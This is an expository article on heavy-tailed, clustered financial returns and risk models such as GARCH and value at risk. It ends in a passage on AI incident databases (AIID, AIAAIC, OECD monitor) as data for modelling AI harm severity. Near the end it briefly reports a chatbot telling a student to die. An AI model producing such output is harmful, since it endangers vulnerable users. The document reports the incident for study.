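# Heavy tails and volatility clustering in financial returns as a guide to modelling AI incident severity

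## What are heavy tails and volatility clustering, and how well are they established in returns?

Heavy tails and volatility clustering are two statistical regularities in financial asset prices. A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values far more often than a normal (Gaussian) distribution does, and price changes in stocks, currencies and commodities have heavy tails. Volatility clustering is the tendency of large price changes, of either sign, to come in runs, with calmer periods between them. Both properties affect how often an investor should expect a very large loss and whether other large losses are likely to occur around the same time.

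Heavy tails and clustering would also matter for AI incidents. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, and its severity is the size of that harm in a stated unit, such as deaths, people affected or money. If severities have heavy tails, the average past incident is a poor guide to the worst future one. If incidents cluster, a quiet year is weak evidence about the long run. The questions are therefore whether incident records show both patterns, whether that would rule out a Gaussian or similar estimate of AI harm, and where incidents differ too much from markets for the comparison to hold. The market evidence comes first because it is less uniform than the usual summary suggests.

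### Returns, tails and exponents

A return is the proportional change in an asset's price over a fixed interval, such as a minute or a day. Researchers usually measure it as a log-return,

r(t) = log p(t) − log p(t − 1),

where p(t) is the price at time t. For small moves the two measures nearly coincide (a 1% rise is a log-return of 0.00995). Log-returns also add up: the log-return for a week is the sum of the log-returns for its days.

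The survival function of a quantity X, S(x) = P(X > x), is the probability that X exceeds a given size x. The tail is the behaviour of S(x) at large x. A light tail falls at least as fast as an exponential, and the Gaussian's falls faster. A heavy tail falls more slowly than any exponential.

Two heavy-tailed families come up again and again. In a power law,

S(x) ≈ C · x^(−α) for large x,

where C is a constant and α is the tail exponent. Doubling the size divides the probability by 2^α, wherever one starts: by 8 if α is 3. A smaller α means a heavier tail. The exponent also settles which averages exist. The mean is infinite if α is 1 or less and the variance is infinite if α is 2 or less. Kurtosis, a measure of peakedness and tail weight that uses fourth powers, is infinite if α is 4 or less. An infinite variance sounds like a mathematician's curiosity, but it has a plain symptom: the variance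 computed from a sample never settles down, because every so often a new record arrives and drags it upward.

The lognormal is the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm is Gaussian. It also has a heavy tail, but its mean, variance and kurtosis are all finite. On a plot with logarithmic axes, a power-law tail is a straight line, while a lognormal tail bends downward. The bend can be so slight that the two look alike over the range of a real data set.

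### Five standard deviations under two models

Under a Gaussian distribution, a daily move of more than five standard deviations in either direction has a probability of about 0.00000057, or once in 1.74 million trading days. At 252 trading days a year, that is once in about 6,900 years.

Now swap the Gaussian for a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve whose tails follow a power law with α = 3, and rescale it to the same variance. The probability of a move beyond k standard deviations is then

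P(|X| > k) = 1 − (2/π) · [arctan k + k/(1 + k²)].

At k = 5 this comes to 0.00324, or once in about 309 trading days. The same arithmetic at other sizes gives:

| Move beyond | Gaussian: once in | Student t, same variance: once in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 3.2 days | 5.5 days |
| 2 standard deviations | 22 days | 25 days |
| 3 standard deviations | 370 days | 72 days |
| 5 standard deviations | about 6,900 years | 309 days |
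| 10 standard deviations | about 2.6 × 10²⁰ years | about 9.5 years |

The Gaussian and the Student t give almost the same frequency of moves beyond two standard deviations, and the Student t gives fewer beyond one. Checking a Gaussian against ordinary days will therefore reveal little wrong with it. Moves beyond ten standard deviations are about eight times rarer than moves beyond five under the Student t, as α = 3 implies, but many orders of magnitude rarer under the Gaussian.

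These figures follow from the two formulas and do not describe any particular market. They are also long-run averages, so they don't show how the moves are spaced. The tail of a distribution determines how many large moves to expect but not their timing, which clustering describes. Five such moves in one bad month and then none for six years would also average roughly one in 309 days.

### From cotton prices to an exponent near 3

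The French mathematician Louis Bachelier introduced the Gaussian distribution to finance in 1900, when he modelled successive price changes as independent draws from it. In *The Behavior of Stock-Market Prices*, the economist Eugene Fama (1965) pointed out that a model of this kind, a random walk, makes two separate hypotheses, that successive changes are independent and that they follow some probability distribution. Heavy tails contradict Bachelier's choice of distribution, while volatility clustering contradicts independence. The evidence for each is different, and a market could in principle show one without the other.

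The modern challenge to Gaussian models of price changes began with Mandelbrot's work on cotton prices in *The Variation of Certain Speculative Prices* (1963). Mandelbrot credited the economist Wesley Mitchell with noticing in 1915 that price changes have too many outliers for a Gaussian, and set out to replace the model instead of trimming the outliers. He plotted the survival functions of cotton price changes on logarithmic axes, using daily changes in New York for 1900–1905, daily changes in a US index for 1944–58, and monthly changes for 1880–1940. The curves had nearly the same shape, differed mainly in scale, and lay close to a theoretical curve with an exponent of 1.7.

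That curve belongs to the family of stable laws, for which the sum of independent draws has the same shape as a single draw, up to a change of scale. The Gaussian is the member with α = 2 and the only one with finite variance. The infinite variance at α = 1.7 is consistent with Mandelbrot's observation that the sample variance of cotton price changes varied erratically and approached no limit, in a sample he called enormous by economic standards. Under a stable law with α below 2, one day or a few days account for nearly all of a huge monthly move, whereas under a Gaussian the move is the sum of many moderately large daily ones.

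The same paper contains the classic statement of volatility clustering, that "large changes tend to be followed by large changes-of either sign". Mandelbrot credited the economist Hendrik Houthakker with stressing this pattern in daily cotton prices, and accepted that his own model, which assumed independent changes, needed refinement.

Mandelbrot (2001) recalled that Fama soon extended the stable model beyond cotton. Fama's 1965 paper reported strong support for the random walk model of stock prices, including its assumption that successive price changes are independent. This conflicts less with clustering than it seems to, because Fama distinguished dependence that a statistician can detect from dependence that a trader can use to beat buying and holding. Knowing that tomorrow's move will probably be large, but not in which direction, does not tell a trader whether to buy or sell the stock.

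Later data support heavy tails more strongly than they support an exponent of 1.7. Records of individual trades let researchers look much further into the tail. *Inverse Cubic Law for the Distribution of Stock Price Variations* used every trade in all stocks on three major US markets in 1994 and 1995, and found exponents of 3.1 for gains and 2.84 for losses over a range from 2 to 100 standard deviations. An exponent near 3, unlike one of 1.7, implies a finite variance and rules out the stable laws.

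The tail slope alone is weaker evidence against stable laws than it seems. Mandelbrot showed that the tail of a stable law with α between roughly 1.5 and 2 falls more steeply at first than it does eventually, so a limited sample overstates the exponent. A second test is to compare returns over different intervals. Under a stable law, the distribution of returns has the same shape over minutes and months. If the variance is finite and the dependence between returns is not too strong, the central limit theorem implies that sums of many returns approach a Gaussian. Returns over longer intervals do look more Gaussian, which favours finite variance.

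*Towards Realistic and Interpretable Market Simulations* (2025) describes estimates of the tail exponent from other markets and sampling frequencies as consistently around 3. *Financial Return Distributions* (2021) recounts estimates between 2.5 and 4, depending on the stock, and concludes that the pattern should not be called a law. It adds that exponentials and stretched exponentials (curves that fall like an exponential of a power of x) can also approximate the tails. A typical value near 3 is compatible with real variation from stock to stock, and someone estimating the chance of a crash should allow for that variation instead of assuming exactly 3.

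### Cont's eleven facts

By 2001 there were decades of such findings, and the mathematician Rama Cont collected them into a list in *Empirical properties of asset returns* (Cont, 2001). He called them stylized facts, meaning properties that recur across many instruments, markets and periods. In a passage that Sewell reproduces in *Stylized Facts*, Cont acknowledged that keeping only what many studies have in common gains generality but loses precision.

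Several of the facts concern time, and need two more terms. Autocorrelation is the correlation of a series with its own earlier values at a given lag. For returns at lag τ it is

C(τ) = corr( r(t), r(t + τ) ).

A series is stationary if the statistical law behind it does not change over time. Analysts rely heavily on this property because each market has only one history, so they have to average over dates, which works only if the dates are comparable. Mandelbrot checked this crudely for cotton by splitting monthly data from 1816 to 1940 into shorter periods. He conjectured that the distribution had kept its shape, except perhaps during the Civil War and periods of price controls, but that its scale had changed, which would make even this favourable case stationary only in shape.

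According to Cont, returns seem to have a heavy, power-law-like tail, with an exponent between 2 and 5 in most data sets. This excludes the Gaussian and the stable laws with infinite variance, but Cont adds that the exact form of the tail is difficult to determine.

**Volatility clustering** is the tendency for days of large price moves to be followed by more such days. Volatility is the variability of a price, and its simplest measure is the absolute return |r(t)|, the size of a move regardless of direction. Cont claims that measures of volatility have positive autocorrelation over several days.

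**Slow decay.** Returns themselves have almost no autocorrelation beyond about 20 minutes. The autocorrelation of absolute returns, by contrast, stays positive for a long time and falls roughly as

corr( |r(t)|, |r(t + τ)| ) ∝ τ^(−β), with β between 0.2 and 0.4.

A series can be uncorrelated with its past and still depend on it. Suppose each return is a size multiplied by a sign, where a fair coin picks the sign and the size drifts slowly between high and low. Yesterday's return then doesn't help predict today's direction, so the autocorrelation of returns is zero, but yesterday's size is still a good predictor of today's. A test that measures only correlations between returns would miss this dependence.

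The correlation decays slowly. With β = 0.3, it halves each time the lag grows tenfold, so a quarter of the lag-1 value remains at lag 100. An exponential decay that also halved the correlation between lags 1 and 10 would leave about one two-thousandth of the lag-1 value at lag 100. Market turbulence therefore fades without a characteristic time after which it is over.

### Do the facts hold in modern markets?

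Cont drew on studies of different assets, and no single asset supplied evidence for all eleven facts. Markets have also become much faster since the mid-1990s, when the typical gap between trades in the thirty stocks of the Dow Jones Industrial Average was about 23 seconds. By 2018–19 it was under a thousandth of a second. In *Revisiting Cont's stylized facts for modern stock markets*, Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues (2025) tested all eleven facts on one consistent set of stocks, which they believe nobody had done before.

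*Microstructure and Macrobehavior in the Modern U.S. Equity Market*, a dissertation by Ratliff-Crain (2026), includes the study and gives its details. The data are all reported trades in the thirty Dow stocks from 18 October 2018 to 19 March 2019, about 232 million trades over 101 full trading days. The team measured returns in clock-time (per minute, for instance) and in event-time, which advances one step with each trade. Trading is busiest near the open and the close, so they removed that daily pattern from the clock-time returns before most tests. To judge whether a result was more than noise, they resampled blocks of the data a thousand times and looked for signals consistent across stocks.

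The table below gives the verdicts in the published study, alongside those in an earlier preprint. Each cell shows clock-time first and event-time second.

| Cont's fact | What it asserts | Published study | Preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Absence of autocorrelation | Returns barely correlate with earlier returns, except over very short intervals | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 2. Heavy tails | Extreme returns follow something like a power law | yes / yes | yes / yes |
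| 3. Gain/loss asymmetry | Prices show large falls but no equally large rises | no / no | no / no |
| 4. Aggregational Gaussianity | Returns over longer intervals look more Gaussian | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5. Intermittency | Volatility comes in irregular bursts | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 6. Volatility clustering | Volatile periods tend to follow volatile periods | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 7. Conditional heavy tails | Tails stay heavy, though less so, after a correction for clustering with models such as GARCH | yes / yes | yes / yes |
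| 8. Slow decay | The autocorrelation of absolute returns falls slowly with the lag | yes / yes | weak / yes |
| 9. Leverage effect | Volatility correlates negatively with returns | no / no | no / no |
| 10. Volume/volatility correlation | Trading volume correlates with volatility | yes / no | yes / no |
| 11. Asymmetry in timescales | Volatility over long intervals predicts volatility over short ones better than the reverse | no / no | weak / no |

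The published paper reports support for eight facts and not for the other three, or support for seven if measured in event-time. The preprint, which Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues (2024) also titled *Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets*, covers ten stocks over 103 days. Its abstract gives the same eight and three, but its discussion lists eight facts as supported, one as weakly supported and two as unsupported. The difference is the asymmetry in timescales, which went from weakly supported in that discussion to unsupported in the published paper. In the published paper's larger sample, all thirty stocks still had the expected sign in clock-time at the first lag, though by less than 0.05 in the weakest case, and the pattern disappeared at later lags. The evidence is much the same in both versions, but the grading is stricter in the published one.

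The failures also apply only to single stocks within the trading day. Skewness and the link between returns and later volatility varied in sign from stock to stock, so neither gain/loss asymmetry nor the leverage effect appeared consistently. Earlier studies that Ratliff-Crain reviews found both effects in stock indices, and the leverage effect in daily data too. Five months of intraday prices cannot show whether those longer-horizon results still hold.

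Volatility clustering was clear. The autocorrelation of absolute returns started positive and decayed slowly over more than 100 lags, although for some stocks it fell below zero at longer lags. The decay exponents ranged from about 0.2 to 0.6 for one-minute returns and from 0.1 to 0.4 for trade-to-trade returns, a wider spread than Cont's 0.2 to 0.4. Returns from one trade to the next were negatively correlated, between −0.35 and −0.5, which is typical when trades bounce between buyers' and sellers' quoted prices. Beyond the first couple of lags, the correlation was weak and had no consistent sign.

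Ratliff-Crain's team also took the largest 1% of absolute returns for each stock, counted how many fell in each window of time, and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. Independent events at a constant rate (a Poisson process) give a ratio of 1, and a higher ratio is called overdispersion. The ratio was between 1.28 and 1.92 for one-minute returns in half-hour windows, and between 33 and 72 for single-trade returns in blocks of 1,000 trades. The test needs only the dates of events that pass a threshold, so one can run it on far cruder records than a price series.

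Safari, Janisch and Lehéricy (2025) found similar results with much longer data in *International Financial Markets Through 150 Years*. They examined futures, bonds, currencies and commodities, with monthly series going back to 1871, plus minute-by-minute prices of Bitcoin and Ethereum. Their data supported seven of the eleven facts. Slow decay was among the better-supported ones, with a fitted exponent of 0.38 for monthly data, 0.45 for daily, 0.33 for intraday and 0.28 for the cryptocurrencies. The absence of autocorrelation in returns held in traditional markets but less well in cryptocurrencies. Safari and colleagues also reasonably question the evidence for aggregational Gaussianity. Longer intervals leave fewer observations and so fewer extremes, which may explain part of the apparent drift toward a Gaussian.

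The exact shape of the tail is the least settled part of all this. To estimate it, Ratliff-Crain picked a threshold x_min above which a power law fitted best and applied the standard estimator,

α = n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min),

where the sum runs over the n returns x_i at or above the threshold. For raw one-minute returns this gave exponents between about 2 and 4. (The dissertation states them one unit higher, because it uses the exponent of the density instead of the survival function.) With the daily pattern of activity removed, they rose to between 3.6 and 5.0. For single trades they were between 1 and 3, low enough that even the variance might be infinite if the power law is right.

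The tail of returns may not follow a power law. On one-minute returns the exponential never fitted better than the power law, so a tail that light is a poor description. But the comparison between the power law and the lognormal was inconclusive, or favoured the lognormal, for most of the raw one-minute tails. Regulation is another reason for doubt, because a power law sets no upper limit on the size of a move. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, hundreds of US securities traded more than 60% below their prices of a few minutes earlier. Since 2013, US rules have blocked trades too far from a stock's recent average price, with a limit of 5% either way for the most liquid stocks during most of the day. Ratliff-Crain therefore does not rule out that all the moments are finite.

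The dataset contains 232 million trades, but when returns are measured over an hour, many of the fitted tails contain fewer than 100 observations. The left tail for United Technologies contains 11, and its estimated exponent is 4.65, plus or minus 2.75.

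## What did these facts rule out in financial risk estimates?

Heavy tails and clustering matter to banks because regulators and risk managers summarise the danger of a portfolio in one or two numbers that depend almost entirely on the tail. The commonest is value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio exceeds with a stated small probability over a stated period. If the one-day 99% VaR is $1 million, the portfolio should lose more than $1 million on about one day in a hundred. Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss on those bad days. With L for the loss and q for the confidence level,

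P(L > VaR_q) = 1 − q and ES_q = E[L | L > VaR_q].

McNeil and Frey (1999), in *Estimation of Tail-Related Risk Measures for Heteroscedastic Financial Time Series*, describe the then-current international rule that a bank's capital had to cover its ten-day trading losses 99% of the time. They also report two objections to VaR: it does not measure how large losses can be in the remaining 1% of cases, and it can assign a higher risk to a diversified portfolio than to its parts combined. Suppose each of two independent loans has a 0.7% chance of total loss. The 99% VaR of either loan alone is zero, but the chance that at least one fails is 1.4%, so the VaR of the pair is the loss of one whole loan. Expected shortfall avoids these problems but requires estimating even more extreme losses.

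The easiest way to estimate VaR and expected shortfall is to treat daily returns as independent draws from a Gaussian with constant variance. If we ignore the small average return, the 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations and the expected shortfall is 2.67, so only the standard deviation has to be estimated.

### Losses too large and too close together

*Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) fits this model to 2,013 daily returns of the Dow Jones Industrial Average from 2015 to 2022. The standard deviation is 1.187%, and the estimated probability of losing more than 10% in a day is 1.46 × 10⁻¹⁷, or once in about 270 trillion years. The index had two such losses, log-returns of −10.52% and −13.84%, on 12 and 16 March 2020, with one trading day between them. The estimate was this low even though both losses were in the data used to calculate the standard deviation.

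In the most famous example, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, David Viniar, blamed a fund's losses in August 2007 on "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row." Commentators took this to mean a once-in-100,000-years event. Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* that, under a normal distribution, even one such day should occur only once in 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years. A loss of just eight standard deviations should be rarer than once in the history of the universe.

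A heavy tail explains the size of such losses much better than it explains why they came on consecutive days. Under the Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance, a 25-standard-deviation loss comes about once in 290 years. Dowd and colleagues dismiss the heavy-tail defence in a footnote, on the ground that moving the decimal point a hundred places makes no practical difference, but a tail exponent of 3 moves it more than 130 places, which is enough to matter. If days are independent, however, two such losses in a row come about once in 21 million years. A likelier explanation for the run is that Goldman's estimate of the standard deviation was too small for August 2007.

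How much can one event prove? Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) answers with Bayes' rule, after hearing partners in a failed fund excuse their loss as a "10 sigma" event. If the only alternatives are a Gaussian and a power law,

P(Gaussian | event) = P(G) · P(event | G) / [P(G) · P(event | G) + (1 − P(G)) · P(event | power law)],

where P(G) is the probability one gave the Gaussian beforehand. Someone might start a million to one in favour of the Gaussian. A loss beyond ten standard deviations has a probability of 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ under the Gaussian and 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ under the Student t, so after one such loss the odds are more than 27 trillion to one the other way.

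This is a very strong inference from a single observation, but it assumes that the standard deviation is known. If the true standard deviation had risen fivefold by the week of the loss, the loss was a two-standard-deviation move and is hardly evidence against a Gaussian. A single extreme loss therefore rules out a Gaussian with constant variance, but ruling out Gaussian shocks altogether requires a model of how the variance changes over time.

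### From ARCH to GARCH(1,1)

Before 1982 the usual tool was a rolling standard deviation. As Engle (2001), in *GARCH 101*, describes it, an analyst might forecast tomorrow's variance as the plain average of the last 22 squared surprises in returns. That gives a shock from 22 days ago full weight and a shock from 23 days ago none. Engle's ARCH model (autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity, or variance that depends on the past) let the data determine the weights instead. Bollerslev (1986), in *Generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity*, added past variances to the formula, so that the weights decline smoothly and never quite reach zero. In the simplest version, GARCH(1,1),

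r(t) = σ(t) · z(t),

σ²(t) = ω + a · r²(t − 1) + b · σ²(t − 1),

where r(t) is the return with its average removed and the z(t) are independent Gaussian draws with variance 1. Today's variance is a constant, plus a times yesterday's squared shock, plus b times yesterday's variance.

In Engle's example, the long-run standard deviation is 1%, yesterday's forecast for today was 2%, and today's surprise was 3%. With weights of 0.02, 0.90 and 0.08 on the squares of these three numbers, tomorrow's forecast is √(0.02 × 1 + 0.90 × 4 + 0.08 × 9) = 2.08%. The forecast rises a little after a bad day and drifts back down if no other large surprise follows.

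Taking long-run averages of both sides of the formula gives V = ω + aV + bV, so the long-run variance is V = ω/(1 − a − b), provided a + b is below 1. Subtracting V from both sides of the original formula shows that the expected gap between the variance and V is multiplied by a + b each day, which sets the speed of the drift. With a = 0.10 and b = 0.88, values typical of daily returns, this factor is 0.98, and a variance shock loses half its effect in ln 0.5 / ln 0.98 ≈ 34 days.

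Every shock in this model is Gaussian, yet the returns have heavy tails. Over a long period they are a mixture of Gaussians, some narrow and some wide, and the wide ones supply the extremes. Kurtosis makes this exact. Since the fourth moment of a standard Gaussian is 3,

kurtosis = E[r⁴] / (E[r²])² = 3 · E[σ⁴] / (E[σ²])².

The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so the result is at least 3, and it equals 3 only if the variance is constant. To find E[σ⁴], square the variance equation and take averages, which gives

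E[σ⁴] = V² · [1 − (a + b)²] / [1 − (a + b)² − 2a²].

With the same a and b, the kurtosis is 3 × 0.0396 / 0.0196, or about 6.1.

Basrak, Davis and Mikosch (2002), in *Regular variation of GARCH processes*, proved that the tails are in fact Pareto-like, meaning that they follow a power law far enough out. Apart from the constant, each day multiplies the variance by a·z² + b. This factor averages 0.98 but exceeds 1 on about 27% of days, and a run of such days compounds. *GARCH density and functional forecasts* (2018) gives the tail exponent as 2κ, where κ is the positive solution of

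E[(a·z² + b)^κ] = 1.

For a = 0.10 and b = 0.88, the tail exponent is about 5.6. This tail is heavier than any Gaussian tail but clearly lighter than the tails found in most studies of returns, which report an exponent of about 3.

Clustering accounts for some of the heavy tail but probably not all of it. Engle, for example, fitted the model to ten years of daily returns, ending in March 2000, on a portfolio of 50% Nasdaq stocks, 30% Dow stocks and 20% Treasury bonds. His estimates, a = 0.077 and b = 0.905, imply a kurtosis of about 4.5 if the shocks are Gaussian, while the actual returns had a kurtosis of 7.0. The gap is limited evidence, because with a tail exponent near 3 the true kurtosis is infinite and the 7.0 is specific to this sample.

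The example also shows how much each assumption changes the VaR. For $1 million in this portfolio, a Gaussian with the ten-year standard deviation of 0.83% gives a one-day 99% VaR of about $19,300. By 23 March 2000 markets were turbulent and the GARCH forecast of the standard deviation was 1.46%, which raised the VaR to $33,977. Replacing the Gaussian shocks with the observed distribution of residuals (returns divided by their forecast standard deviation) raised it again, to $39,996. (Engle's stated residual quantile of 2.844 would actually give about $41,500, so one of the printed figures must be slightly wrong.) On 14 April the portfolio lost $67,000, about eight times the ten-year standard deviation.

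### McNeil and Frey's two-step method

Engle's last step used the observed residuals directly, so it works only within their range. McNeil and Frey wanted to estimate more extreme quantiles, and their method treats clustering and tails separately.

They first fit a GARCH(1,1) model, with a small term for correlation between successive returns, to the last 1,000 days of losses. They then divide each day's prediction error by that day's estimated standard deviation, which removes the changes in volatility and leaves residuals that should be roughly independent. In their Standard & Poor's (S&P) data, this step removed most of the visible autocorrelation in the absolute values.

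They then take the 100 largest residuals and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which these exceed a threshold u:

P(Z − u > y | Z > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ),

where β sets the scale and ξ the shape. The choice isn't arbitrary. For nearly all the common continuous distributions, a theorem from the 1970s shows that excesses over a high enough threshold approach this form. A positive ξ means a power law with tail exponent 1/ξ. A value of zero covers the exponential and the Gaussian, and also the lognormal, despite its heavy tail. A negative ξ means that the losses have an upper limit.

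For 1,000 days of the S&P index that include the crash of October 1987, they estimated u = 1.215, β = 0.568 and ξ = 0.224, which gives a tail exponent of about 4.5. The 99% quantile of the residuals is then 2.93, against 2.33 for a Gaussian, and the expected shortfall is 4.15, against 2.67. Multiplying these by tomorrow's forecast standard deviation gives the portfolio's VaR and expected shortfall. The VaR is 2.9% of the portfolio if the forecast is 1%, and 8.8% if it is 3%. However, the standard error of ξ was 0.122, so even with the crash in the sample, we can't quite reject ξ = 0 at the usual 95% level.

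McNeil and Frey backtested the method by comparing its forecasts with what happened next in five daily series: the S&P index for 1960–93, the German DAX index and BMW shares for 1973–96, the dollar–sterling exchange rate for 1980–96 and gold for 1980–97. For each day, they refitted the model to the previous 1,000 days, forecast the next day's VaR and recorded an exceedance if the loss was larger. A correct 99% VaR should produce exceedances on 1% of days.

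| Exceedances of the 99% VaR | S&P | DAX | BMW | Dollar–sterling | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days tested | 7,414 | 5,146 | 5,146 | 3,274 | 3,413 |
| Expected | 74 | 51 | 51 | 33 | 34 |
| Two-step method | 73 | 55 | 48 | 35 | 25 |
| GARCH, Gaussian shocks | 104 | 74 | 86 | 56 | 43 |
| GARCH, Student t shocks | 78 | 61 | 52 | 40 | 29 |
| Pareto tail, no volatility filter | 86 | 59 | 55 | 35 | 25 |

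The comparison leaves out the Gaussian with constant variance, but it includes models that each correct only one of its two faults. GARCH with Gaussian shocks tracks changing volatility but still gets the tail wrong. It had about 40% too many exceedances on the S&P, and a binomial test rejected it on every series except gold. Across the three levels McNeil and Frey tried (95%, 99% and 99.5%), the test rejected it in 11 of 15 cases and never rejected the two-step method. The two rejections at the 95% level were for too few exceedances, so the Gaussian model overstated moderate losses and understated extreme ones.

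The Pareto tail without a volatility filter passed on all five series at the 99% level, but the test counted exceedances without checking when they happened. Timing matters because a bank with the expected number of bad days over thirty years can still fail if they all come in one month. Plots of the DAX around the 1987 crash show losses exceeding this slow-moving VaR several times in a row. McNeil and Frey did not formally test the spacing, although such tests exist. *GARCH-UGH* (2021) gives the independence of exceedances the same importance as their rate, and takes clustered exceedances as a sign that a model handles volatility badly.

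Expected shortfall was a harder test. McNeil and Frey checked whether losses that exceeded the VaR were larger on average than the forecast shortfall. When the model assumed Gaussian shocks, the losses were larger for every series, and the differences were highly significant. The two-step method did better but underestimated the shortfall in 4 of 15 cases, including the S&P at both 99% and 99.5%.

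Later work found limits in the method but did not justify a return to Gaussian tails. Sun and Zhou (2012), in *How to apply GARCH model in risk management*, argue that McNeil and Frey's diagnosis of heavy-tailed residuals is unreliable when the GARCH process is close to non-stationary, a reasonable concern when a + b is 0.98. Using their own test, they still found downside tails heavier than a Gaussian's. Laurini and Tawn (2009), in *Regular variation and extremal dependence of GARCH residuals*, report that extreme residuals often still depend on each other after filtering, so the GARCH filter does not always remove all the clustering.

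For some stocks, the residuals have little tail heaviness left. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) applies two versions of the filter to three French stocks over 2,777 days. Its estimates of ξ range from 0.00 to 0.12, each based on 129 to 153 exceedances. Standard errors for samples of that size are around 0.09, so none of the estimates is clearly different from zero.

### What the facts leave open

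Variance can still be a useful measure of risk when returns have heavy tails. It would be useless under Mandelbrot's infinite-variance laws, but a tail exponent near 3 counts against those laws as well as against the Gaussian. The variance is hard to estimate, however, because the sampling error depends on the kurtosis, which is infinite at that exponent. Estimates therefore converge slowly, and a single crash can change them a lot.

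Finite variance also means that the distribution of returns approaches a Gaussian as they are summed over longer periods, but volatility clustering slows this. If daily returns were independent with a kurtosis of 6.1, monthly returns (21 trading days) would have a kurtosis of about 3.15, close to the Gaussian value of 3. In the GARCH example with the same daily kurtosis, the monthly figure is about 6.7, higher than the daily one, because volatile days tend to fall in the same month. Over a year of 252 trading days, it is still about 4.4. A Gaussian can therefore be a bad model of monthly returns even when it is tolerable for long periods.

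As daily returns are added over longer periods, their distribution also approaches a Gaussian first in the middle and last in the far tail. For independent daily returns with power-law tails, an enormous monthly loss is about 21 times as likely as an equally large daily loss, because a month has about 21 trading days and any one of them can account for nearly all of the loss. Under the earlier Student t distribution, a monthly move of more than five monthly standard deviations in either direction occurs about once a century, compared with once in 145,000 years under a Gaussian.

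To get the ten-day risk figure that regulators wanted, banks commonly used a shortcut, multiplying the one-day VaR by the square root of ten. On the S&P, McNeil and Frey expected 74 losses beyond the ten-day 99% VaR. They counted 206 with the shortcut and 85 when they simulated ten-day paths from their fitted model. The shortcut did much better for gold and the exchange rate.

The right estimate also depends on the decision. A trader setting tomorrow's limits needs the distribution given current volatility, while someone asking how large a loss to expect once in five years needs the long-run distribution, which mixes calm and turbulent periods. One of McNeil and Frey's referees worried that capital requirements tied to current volatility would fluctuate wildly. McNeil and Frey replied that a bank can cut its exposure faster than it can raise capital, and that measuring a risk is a separate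 problem from setting a capital rule.

These facts do not identify a single replacement for the Gaussian. In a passage quoted on the web page *Finance*, Cont says that the stylized facts may be too imprecise to distinguish among parametric models, yet are so constraining that it is hard to construct any process with all of them. GARCH(1,1), for example, does not reproduce the slow decay of autocorrelation. When a + b = 0.98, the autocorrelation of its squared returns is practically zero after 1,000 days, whereas a power-law decay with exponent 0.3 would leave about an eighth of the lag-1 value. The tail exponent of a GARCH process also depends on its parameters. The exponent is about 28 when a and b are both 0.1, and *Moments for self-normalized partial sums* (2026) studies GARCH processes with exponents between 1 and 2, where the variance is infinite.

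Models that reproduce both heavy tails and volatility clustering can still give different predictions for the worst days. In a standard stochastic volatility model, volatility has its own source of randomness instead of responding to past returns. Such a model can have the same tail exponent as a GARCH model and the same visible clustering of ordinary large moves. But as the threshold for an extreme return rises, the returns beyond it become isolated in the stochastic volatility model and still cluster in the GARCH model. Many extreme days would be needed to tell which model fits better, and even a long record has few. Kuester, Mittnik and Paolella (2006), in *Value-at-Risk Prediction*, compared VaR methods on more than thirty years of daily Nasdaq returns and found that most performed inadequately, although the regulatory rules of the time would have accepted several of them.

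## What do AI incident records measure, and what does selective reporting do to them?

An exchange logs every trade, so researchers who study returns have data on small moves as well as large ones. An AI incident enters the record only if someone notices the harm, connects it with an AI system and publishes an account, and an editor or a program then finds that account. Each of these steps is more likely for some incidents than for others, which can change the shape of the tail that a statistician measures.

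### The main records

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public catalogue of AI incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues) defines these as "harm events to individuals and society". Members of the public and specialists submit reports, mostly media coverage, and the database groups reports of the same event into one incident. It held 1,200 incidents with 5,300 reports in October 2025 (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*) and 1,597 incidents by 27 July 2026 (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026, *The AI incident disclosure shadow*).

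People also choose the entries in the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, instead clusters news reports. It includes hazards, where harm could have occurred but did not.

None of the three databases comes close to covering even the incidents that reached the news. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined all three as they stood in early September 2026, dropped OECD entries in which no harm had occurred or no AI system had contributed, and merged the duplicates. That left 9,001 incidents since January 2016, of which 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC and 6,129 from the OECD monitor. Incidents that the OECD monitor shared with either of the other two were counted under those databases, so about two-thirds of the incidents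 appeared only in the OECD monitor. The AIID had about 1,600 records that summer, so more than a thousand of the 2,872 must have come from AIAAIC alone.

California's record of self-driving car collisions comes from mandatory reports. Every company that tests autonomous vehicles on the state's public roads must report any collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days and its autonomous mileage every year, or face penalties.

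| Record | How an event gets in | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | People submit reports, and editors group them by event | 1,597 incidents (July 2026) |
| AIAAIC | People select incidents and controversies | With the AIID, 2,872 incidents after merging (September 2026) |
| OECD monitor | News reports on incidents and hazards form clusters | A further 6,129 incidents after screening and merging (September 2026) |
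| California DMV | Companies must report collisions | 793 collision reports in the data of Abraham and colleagues |

### From one victim to a whole population

The amount of harm varies from one entry to another. Allmendinger and colleagues follow the AIID in counting a harmful event or a continuing episode, together with any later lawsuits, as one incident. Two of their examples involve Google in November 2024, and each counts as one incident. In the first, its Gemini chatbot told a student to die. In the second, changes to its search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish media outlets by 60–80%.

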